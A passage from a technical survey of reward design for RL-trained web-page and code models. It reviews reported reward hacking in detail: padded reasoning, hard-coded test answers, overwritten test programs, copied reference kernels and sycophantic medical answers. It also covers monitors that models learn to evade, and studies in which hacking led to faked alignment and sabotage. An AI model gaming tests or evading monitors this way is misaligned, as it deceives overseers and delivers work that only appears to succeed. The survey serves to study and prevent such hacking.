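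These results support starting RL from a capable released model, but WebCatalyst's developers write that RL "complements rather than replaces SFT", because the model's visual style, animation and ability to build complex pages came from earlier training.

### Cheaper feedback, and other ways to use the page

*ReLook* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge that views a page without interacting with it. A vision-language model scores three screenshots, taken once the page has loaded and then one and two seconds later. A page that fails to render receives no reward. During training, the judge also suggests changes and the model revises its page. With Qwen2.5-7B, the score on a visual benchmark rose from 21.6 to 27.9. In a blind comparison of 100 tasks, people preferred the trained model's page in 50 and the original model's page in 20, a difference that would rarely occur by chance.

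Timed screenshots can show that an animation is stuck, but not that a button doesn't work. When Li and colleagues used the visual reward without the revisions, Qwen's visual score rose by 3.3 points, but its pass rate on a separate set of unit tests fell from 65.0% to 63.3%. The full method raised the pass rate to 67.5%.

Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *WebGen-R1* that agents are too slow, expensive and unreliable for RL. Their model fills in a fixed template for a multi-page website, which removes many ways to break the build. A website that fails the format checks or the build gets a reward of 0. Any other website gets a screenshot score of up to 5, plus 0.1 if it logs no errors and 0.1 if the model put its reasoning between the required tags.

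After SFT on 600 examples and then RL, 96% of the websites displayed, compared with 31% after SFT alone. Functional success rose much less, from 20.1% to 29.2%, so most of the websites that displayed still failed their functional tests. RL without SFT reached 18.2% functional success. The trained model had the highest appearance score of all the models tested, including much larger ones, but GPT-4o judged appearance in both training and testing.

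*WebGen-Agent* (Lu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system that writes and revises websites over many steps, with an agent supplying part of the reward. After each step, one model scores a screenshot and an agent tests the website's functions, and the reward is the sum of the two scores. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B completed 12.4% of tests before training, 38.9% after SFT on about 700 examples and 45.4% after RL. RL with only the screenshot score reached 40.2%, and RL with only the agent's score reached 40.4%, so each score was much less useful without the other. With only the agent's score, appearance stayed at 3.4 out of 5, its level after SFT. Agent judges therefore risk the visual damage seen in WebCatalyst but do not always cause it.

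Chen and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison by also training their model with an agent's verdicts in place of WebGrader's browser scripts. That version completed 42.7% of WebGen-Bench's tests, compared with 44.1% for the version trained with the first script and 52.0% for the version trained with the final one. On the second benchmark it passed 29.3%, again the lowest of the three.

This result is evidence against using agents to judge interaction, but it is weaker because the grader's own developers set up the agent baseline and because ordinary websites suit scripts better than games do. WebGrader is also partly an agent, since a model plans the tests and judges the evidence, and only the actions run as a script.

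| System | Feedback during RL | Released model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLook | Timed screenshots | 21.6 | – | 27.9 |
| WebGen-R1 | Screenshots and error logs | 1.6 | 20.1 | 29.2 |
| WebGen-Agent | Screenshots and an agent | 12.4 | 38.9 | 45.4 |
| WebGrader | Written browser tests and screenshots | 14.9 | 33.6 | 52.0 |
| WebCatalyst | An agent that plays, and a reference page | 48.8 | – | 56.9 |

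All rows except ReLook's use WebGen-Bench, but scores are comparable only within a row. The untrained Qwen3-8B scored 3.7% in Jiang and colleagues' tests and 34.1% in Lu and colleagues', where it could revise its work and a different model judged the result.

### Rubrics and smaller judges

A judge that gives one overall score may be strict with one page and lenient with the next. A rubric, which lists the criteria for a task and their weights, is meant to prevent this. The best test comes from tool use, in *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context*, where Gupta, Vajreshwari and colleagues (2026) trained small models, without SFT, on about 300 tasks that required several online tools. GPT-5 wrote a rubric for each task once, before training. A judge then scored every attempt from 0 to 1 on each criterion, such as whether the answer used what the tools had returned, and the weighted scores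 formed the reward.

They compared GPT-4o with a much smaller judge, Qwen3-30B. The table gives task fulfilment out of 10, which a third model, o4-mini, scored.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| No RL | 2.33 | 2.73 |
| GPT-4o, overall score | 3.02 | 3.25 |
| Qwen3-30B, overall score | 2.84 | 3.12 |
| GPT-4o, rubric | 3.13 | 3.43 |
| Qwen3-30B, rubric | 3.18 | 3.87 |

Rubrics helped with both judges and both models. Gupta and colleagues also conclude that the small judge beats the large one when both use rubrics, but its lead was only 0.05 points for one of the two models. A safer conclusion is that a small judge with a good rubric is good enough, which matters when a training run needs thousands of judgments.

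Automatic judgments of web pages match human ratings more closely when an agent uses the page than when a model relies on screenshots and a rubric. WebCatalyst's developers rated more than 70 pages themselves, without knowing which model had made each one, and compared their ratings with those of several automatic judges. A model that read only the source code had a correlation of 0.07 with the human ratings. Screenshots and a rubric for each task raised this to 0.31. When an agent used the page, the correlation was 0.61 with Qwen3.6-27B as player and judge, 0.84 with Qwen3.8-27B and 0.81 with GPT-5.6 Terra.

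Training with Qwen3.6-27B, the weakest of these three agents, left the total for games practically unchanged at 68.9. Function rose to 62.4, almost as high as with GPT-5.6 Terra, but appearance fell to 75.4. Training with Qwen3.8-27B, which a developer can run locally, raised the total to 72.4 and led to the best accuracy on ordinary websites, 59.0%.

### Doubts about agents as judges

An earlier study was much less favourable to agents. *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) collected 654 pairs of web pages and asked experts which page in each pair was better. Human judges agreed with the experts' labels 84.6% of the time. The best model, which compared the code and screenshots of both pages, agreed 70.3% of the time, and an agent that used the pages agreed only 60.6%.

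Part of that gap comes from the method of comparison. The agent graded each page separately, and when GPT-4.1 did the same from code and screenshots, it agreed 60.9% of the time. Using the page therefore didn't help, but it did little harm. WebDevJudge reports that planning and execution errors accumulated, and that agents often reported working features as missing because they had failed to operate them. Agents have improved since 2025, so the figures are probably out of date, but marking working features as missing is a serious problem for RL because it penalizes good pages that are hard for an agent to operate.

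Lu and colleagues report that human annotators accepted about 90% of their agent's scores. But the annotators saw each score before judging it, which may have swayed them. They also worked from the agent's record of its session, so they could not discover what the agent had failed to try.

WebCatalyst's high correlations also need caution. The researchers rated the pages themselves, and the pages came from seven or eight models of very different ability. As with CogEvol's human ratings, this mixture makes ranking easier than it is in GRPO, where all five pages come from one model and answer the same request.

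### Probes and agents compared

CogEvol's probe is faster and cheaper than WebCatalyst's agent and judges. The probe takes 7.5 to 13 seconds per page and needs no model. The agent and judges use about 122,000 tokens per page, which cost $0.34. A training step of 80 pages took about 40 minutes with six pages in progress at once, or roughly three minutes per page. The 40 steps cost about $1,075, which is affordable because the run needed only 3,200 pages. WebGen-R1's 400 updates used at least 102,000 websites, and judging them at the same price would cost more than $34,000.

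Coverage is the agent's main advantage. It can choose its moves based on what is on the screen, and it can detect that the game marks "Jupiter" as wrong. But WebCatalyst's agent has no drag action, so like CogEvol's probe, it cannot drag cards into slots. It is also limited to eight turns. A quiz with five questions needs ten turns (one click on "Start", five answers and four clicks on "Next"), so the agent would never reach the final score. A probe with no understanding of the quiz might not reach it either. WebGrader can write a longer script to get there, but it too missed more faults when they appeared only after four or more steps.

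The probe is probably more consistent than the agent. It gave identical interactivity scores on 93% of pages across three passes, whereas an agent may interact with a page differently each time. WebCatalyst does not report how much its scores vary between sessions on the same page. If their standard deviation were 5 points and one page were truly 5 points better than another, the agent would rank the two wrongly about 24% of the time. Averaging two sessions per page would reduce this to 16% but require twice as many sessions.

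Models can exploit both the probe and the agent. A page can get past CogEvol's gate with a single working button, and WebCatalyst's model raised its score by making games plainer. The probe's gaps are easier to find and fix, because a developer can read its rules and rerun it on the same page. An agent's gaps are less predictable, but an arbitrary change on the screen isn't enough to satisfy it, because the agent checks whether the change makes sense.

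Combining a probe with the agent seems sensible. The probe could test every page and give 0 to those where nothing responds, and the agent would then play only the rest. This would save money in proportion to the number of pages the probe rejects. That number is largest early in training, when the model also has the most to learn from the simple test.

### A test that would decide

No experiment has yet compared a probe like CogEvol's with an agent like WebCatalyst's under equal conditions. A fair comparison would start every run from the same released model and use the same requests, number of updates and appearance judge. Only the interaction part of the reward would differ, coming from a probe in one group of runs, an agent in another, and both in a third. Each group would need several runs. A further set of probe runs should have the same budget as the agent runs, since a developer could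 spend the money saved by using a probe on longer training.

People who do not know which reward produced a page would then try to complete fixed tasks on it, such as finishing the quiz and reading the correct score. The requests should cover simple pages, games that take more than eight actions, and pages with controls that a probe has to skip. Each person should see only one page per request, because practice on one version would make the next seem easier.

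If 70% of pages are usable with one reward and 80% with the other, the researchers would need about 390 pages per reward for a 90% chance of detecting the difference, and more if pages from the same run often share faults. If training with an agent works better, its advantage should be largest on the long games. If models trained with probes do equally well there, the extra cost of an agent is hard to justify.

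A smaller study that needs no training could come first. People would rank groups of eight pages that one model wrote for the same request, and the researchers would check how often the probe and the agent each put a pair of pages in the same order as people did.

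## Reward hacking and its remedies

CogEvol's models drew fake charts and built games that nobody could play, WebCatalyst's model raised its score by simplifying its pages, and Massoudi and colleagues' reward gave points for a single word in a comment. Models often find such gaps in a reward without any hint. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games built with deliberate loopholes, which models often learned to exploit through RL.

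The exploits fall into five kinds. The table shows how each might look in the quiz page.

| Kind of exploit | What the quiz page does |
|---|---|
| Valid but empty output | It loads without error and shows only a title |
| Special-casing the tests | It returns the expected score for the answers that the test enters, and a wrong score for any others |
| Calling the reference solution | It loads the developer's own working quiz and presents it as new code |
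| Pleasing a judge's taste | It has polished graphics and cheerful messages, but the scoring does not work |
| Interfering with the grader | It changes the test program so that every test reports a pass |

### Padding, memorised tests and agreeable answers

In *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards*, Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2026) trained small vision-language models to answer questions about charts. Before answering, the model has to name the type of chart, copy its data into a JSON table and write out its reasoning. One reward gives a point for a response of 150 to 400 tokens, because very short reasoning leaves out steps. Early in training, some models reached the minimum by adding blank lines or repeating the same step. The padding adds no reasoning, but the responses are still valid and earn the reward, so Sinha and colleagues warn that training can collapse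 into producing them and never recover.

Sinha and colleagues changed the length reward to give half a point at 100 tokens and the full point at 150, so the model could lengthen its reasoning gradually. A response with more than five line breaks in a row now gets nothing for length. That rule does not cover repeated steps, but a separate reward for reasoning that resembles a reference probably discourages them. The reward for the JSON table has a similar gap. An empty table earns one point, about a third of the maximum, if it parses and has fields named "columns" and "rows". Sinha and colleagues do not report that any model exploited this.

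In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues observed both special-casing and interference with the grader. They trained four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on hard programming problems. The reward came from a test program that ran alongside the model's code, so that code could interfere with the test. They also ran every solution through a separate, better protected test that did not affect the reward.

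In all four models, the pass rate on the first test rose above the pass rate on the protected one, mostly because the models had learned to make the test program report a pass. The two Qwen models also passed some of the protected tests, but mainly by hard-coding the expected answers, which worked because those tests used the same inputs. Hu and colleagues had given the models information about the test environment before or during RL, so the experiment does not show how often a model would find the weaknesses on its own. However, Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists hard-coding among the things that current AI systems routinely do to score well.

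Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B to answer patients' medical questions using a reward that imitated a judge biased toward agreement. Each question included the patient's suggested diagnosis, which was right half the time. The model received 1 point for matching a doctor's answer and 0.5 for a wrong answer that matched the patient's suggestion. It learned to agree with wrong suggestions.

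This is partly because always agreeing earns 0.75 points on average, so a model that ignores the suggestion has to be right about three quarters of the time to do better. A judge that gives half marks to an attractive but broken quiz page creates a similar incentive.

### Kevin and the copied reference

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a model to write GPU kernels, the short programs that carry out calculations on a graphics processor. The model receives a calculation written in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and has to write its own kernel that does the same thing faster. The PyTorch version also serves as the reference. The scorer runs both on random inputs and gives

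$$S = \begin{cases} 0.3 + \dfrac{T_{\text{reference}}}{T_{\text{kernel}}} & \text{if the results match,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $T$ is the running time. Random inputs rule out memorised answers, but a copy of the reference is right for every input. It also runs at the reference's speed, so without further checks it earns 1.3. A genuine kernel that runs at half that speed earns only 0.8.

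In early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model often copied the reference, inherited its code, or called it as a fallback in case its own kernel failed. Baronio and colleagues explain that when a model cannot write a correct kernel, the copies are probably the only outputs in the group that receive any reward. GRPO's division by the standard deviation then strongly reinforces those copies. The table applies the scoring formula to groups of 16, the size the researchers used for training without revisions.

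| Group of 16 kernels | Advantage of the copy | Advantage of each genuine working kernel |
|---|---|---|
| One copy, 15 failures | +3.75 | – |
| One copy, four genuine kernels at half speed, 11 failures | +2.28 | +1.16 |
| One copy, four genuine kernels at 1.2 times the speed, 11 failures | +1.20 | +1.49 |

The largest possible advantage in a group of 16 is +3.75. Four slow but working kernels do not remove the problem, because the copy still gets about twice their advantage. Sinha and colleagues limit this amplification by never dividing by less than 1. Under their rule, the lone copy's advantage would be +1.22.

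The first remedy was a stronger starting model, QwQ-32B. Before any kernel training, 11% of its attempts at the test tasks produced a correct kernel within eight revisions, so a group of attempts was more likely to include a genuine kernel. But the model also took a shortcut on tasks that chain several operations. It rewrote only the simple operations and left PyTorch to run the one most worth speeding up.

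Baronio and colleagues then tightened the checks so that a kernel scores 0 if it contains PyTorch's ready-made operations or the programming constructs that earlier copies had relied on. They also fixed the test program, which had run the reference first and left its answer in memory. A kernel that computed only part of the result could take the rest from there and pass. They decided against a bonus for kernels that compile, because with it the model wrote kernels that compiled but gave wrong results.

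The final model solved 82% of the test tasks in at least one of 16 attempts, compared with 56% for QwQ-32B. Its best kernels averaged 1.10 times the reference's speed, up from 0.53. Baronio and colleagues do not count the hacked kernels at any stage or test the two remedies separately. But the scoring formula suggests that a stronger model alone would not have been enough to prevent the hacking, because QwQ-32B's genuine kernels were mostly slower than the reference and a copy of the reference would have scored higher.

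### Repairing the reward and holding tests back

Repairing the reward is the remedy with the best evidence. CogEvol retrained from the same checkpoint with a browser probe and a gate, and performance on games improved instead of declining. However, developers can repair only the gaps they have noticed. Kevin's checks block particular constructs, so a new kind of copy could still pass, and a genuine kernel that uses a forbidden construct receives no reward.

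Held-back tests can reveal gaps that nobody has noticed. If a model's pass rate climbs on the reward's tests but stays flat on the held-back tests, the model is probably hacking. Hu and colleagues' protected test exposed interference this way but missed hard-coded answers, so held-back tests need new inputs as well as a protected program. For the quiz page, a developer could hold back a script that gives different answers in a different order. None of these studies compared a model trained with held-back tests in the reward to one trained without them, so the evidence is about detecting hacks, not preventing them.

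### Staying close to the start and stopping early

A KL penalty, which keeps the model near its starting point, seems to do little to prevent reward hacking. Wong and colleagues used one throughout, yet in all ten runs without a monitor on their hardest set of programming problems, the model learned to cheat by overwriting the tests. Baronio and colleagues found that a KL penalty slowed learning without making training more stable, although they were trying to prevent garbled output rather than hacking.

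A rough calculation shows why the penalty may be too weak. Suppose training maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between whole outputs. Raising a hack from 1% to 99% of outputs can cost as little as

$$\beta\left(0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.01} + 0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.99}\right) \approx 4.5\,\beta,$$

or 0.18 points at DeepSeekMath's $\beta$ of 0.04. In Wong and colleagues' programming task, the same change would raise the average reward by more than 2 points. A $\beta$ large enough to prevent the hack would also prevent most useful learning, because the penalty does not distinguish good changes from bad ones.

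The evidence on stopping early is only indirect. Baronio and colleagues noticed that QwQ-32B always began its reasoning with "Okay," until about step 48 of training, when odd variants such as "Okay Amigos" became more common. Garbled output followed about 15 steps later, which left time to stop. But the odd openings are a sign of instability, and a model can hack its reward while its text looks normal, so a held-out test would be a better guide to when to stop. Stopping early would not have helped with the chart models, whose padding appeared near the start of training.

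### Penalties and easier problems

A developer can have a monitor look for hacks during training and subtract points from the outputs it flags. In Wong and colleagues' programming task, code that compiles earned 0.5 points and passing the tests earned another 3. A hack therefore earned 3.5, while a genuine attempt that succeeded with probability $s$ earned $0.5 + 3s$ on average. If the monitor catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 10% of genuine attempts, a genuine attempt earns more only when the penalty is above

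$$\frac{3 - 3s}{0.9 - 0.1} = 3.75\,(1-s).$$

In the table, the untrained model's success rate is 20% on the hardest set of problems and 49% on the easiest. The 35% is Wong and colleagues' estimate for the point in training when hacking usually takes hold.

| Success rate of genuine attempts | Average reward, no monitor | Reward for a hack, no monitor | Smallest penalty that makes hacking pay less |
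|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.10 | 3.50 | 3.00 |
| 35% | 1.55 | 3.50 | 2.44 |
| 49% | 1.97 | 3.50 | 1.91 |

Easier problems therefore reduce the penalty needed, but without a monitor, hacking still earns more reward than solving them. Consistent with this, the model trained without a monitor learned to hack in all ten runs on the hardest set and in six of ten on the easiest. Hacking also appeared about 70 steps later on the easier problems. Doubling the length of the runs on the easiest set hardly changed the results, so easier problems seem to prevent hacking in some runs, not just delay it.

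Real monitors did worse than the calculation suggests. Wong and colleagues used either a language model as judge or a classifier that reads the trained model's internal activity. With a simple penalty, most runs still ended in hacking because the model learned to produce hacks the monitor missed. An artificial monitor with random errors did at least as well as the real ones, even when it was only 70% accurate, because random errors have no pattern for a model to learn. A monitor's accuracy before training therefore poorly predicts how well it will work during training.

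Wong and colleagues got better results by making the monitors more sensitive, replacing hard problems with easier ones, and using a stronger judge. With the internal classifier, they also discarded flagged outputs instead of penalising them. In the medical task, both monitors then reduced agreement with wrong suggestions by more than 20 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. In a task where the model had learned to invent facts to make biographies more detailed, the judge reduced hacking by 86 points but the classifier by only 9. The researchers conclude that no method fully removed hacking without some loss of performance, and that monitoring cannot replace careful design of the task and its reward.

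Developers can also check outputs after training. In Hu and colleagues' tests, reviewer models blocked most hacked programs but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers accepted more hacks when their input showed that a program had passed the original test, so it is better to leave that result out.

### What the training prompt tells the model

Hu and colleagues also varied how the prompt described hacking, from requesting it to forbidding it. Forbidding hacking delayed and reduced it but did not prevent it. This is expected if hacks still earn a high reward, because RL then reinforces outputs that ignore the instruction.

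Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that the hack is acceptable. This is meant to keep the model from learning a general habit of acting against instructions, which could affect its behaviour on other tasks. It isn't meant to stop the hack itself, so a developer who wants working quiz pages still has to fix the reward.

### Whether hacking stays local

Inoculation matters only if hacking on one task can change a model's behaviour on others. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported evidence of this in November 2025. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, through prompts or extra training documents, and then trained it with RL in programming environments that Anthropic uses in production. The model learned to cheat, but it also cooperated with malicious users, faked agreement with its training goals and, when working as a coding assistant,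 attempted sabotage, including in the study's own code. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists three remedies that worked in that study: preventing the hacking, making safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting.

Later experiments found weaker effects. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the work on open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. Their models hacked consistently, but only some wider misbehaviour followed. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* found hacking without severe wider misbehaviour when RL was the only training. Earlier training on text about cheating may affect how much wider misbehaviour follows, but the studies also differ in their models and tasks.

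A hack can also spread from one model to another. Hu and colleagues showed other models three to ten programs that their reward-hacking Qwen model had written for different tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro then used the same kind of hack in 69 to 77% of its own programs, while GPT-5.5 did so in less than 1%. The hack hardly spread at all when the Qwen model had gone through RL without the earlier training documents.

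Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether RL makes a model more inclined to do what it believes its grader rewards. They took checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from an RL run without safety training and fine-tuned two copies of each, using a different set of invented documents for each copy. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, and the other set described the reverse. They then gave the models a programming task that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often the models broke the promise.

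| Version of o3 | Documents state that the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents state that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. Across 14 coding tests, mostly about harmless preferences such as quotation mark style, the tendency to follow the grader also rose on average during RL, while the effect of other authorities' preferences changed much less. Training a model to hack had a similar result. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, it raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

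The finding does not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a small course project, repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues present a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during RL. They want to help developers identify and directly address the pressures that produce misaligned traits.

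*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, from evolutionary biology, to describe how traits spread. In its simplest form, if an update multiplies the probability of each output by a factor $w$ that averages 1, the share of outputs with a trait changes by

$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(w, z),$$

where $z$ is 1 for an output that has the trait and 0 for one that does not. Suppose 10% of outputs reason about the grader, and the update makes those outputs 1.2 times as likely on average. The share then rises by 2 points, to 12%, even if the reasoning itself had no part in earning the reward. If no output has the trait, the covariance is 0 and the trait cannot spread. The equation closely matched the results of a toy model.

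Task variety favors reasoning about the grader over narrow tricks, because each trick is reinforced only on its own task. Suppose a trick that works on one task starts with odds of 1 in 1,000, reasoning about the grader works on every task but starts with odds of 1 in 100,000, and each successful update multiplies the odds by 1.1. After 100 updates on a single task, both have grown by the same factor, so the trick is still 100 times as common. With ten updates on each of ten tasks, each trick's odds grow by a factor of only 2.6, while the odds of reasoning about the grader grow by a factor of nearly 14,000. Reasoning about the grader is then about 50 times as common as any one trick. In the fuller toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety can also make up for a very low starting probability.

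### Small models with a single task

These results apply only loosely to a small model that learns to write JSON or quiz pages. Its training is the single-task case in the calculation, where a general strategy of reading the grader has no advantage over a narrow trick. The evidence for siding with the grader comes from much larger models. Small models can hack a flawed reward, as Wong and colleagues found with a 4-billion-parameter model and Hu and colleagues found with models of 7 to 14 billion, but neither study shows a change in behaviour on unrelated tasks. For most developers of small models, the likelier harm is a page or query that scores well but does not work.

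The risk is greater if the released starting model has already been through extensive RL on many tasks, because it may already tend to reason about graders. If a small model's hacked programs are reused as SFT examples or reference code for a larger one, the hack could also spread, even if the small model shows no other problems. Running the held-back tests on every example before reusing it would catch many of these cases. A short test on unrelated tasks before and after RL would show whether the model's behaviour has changed elsewhere.
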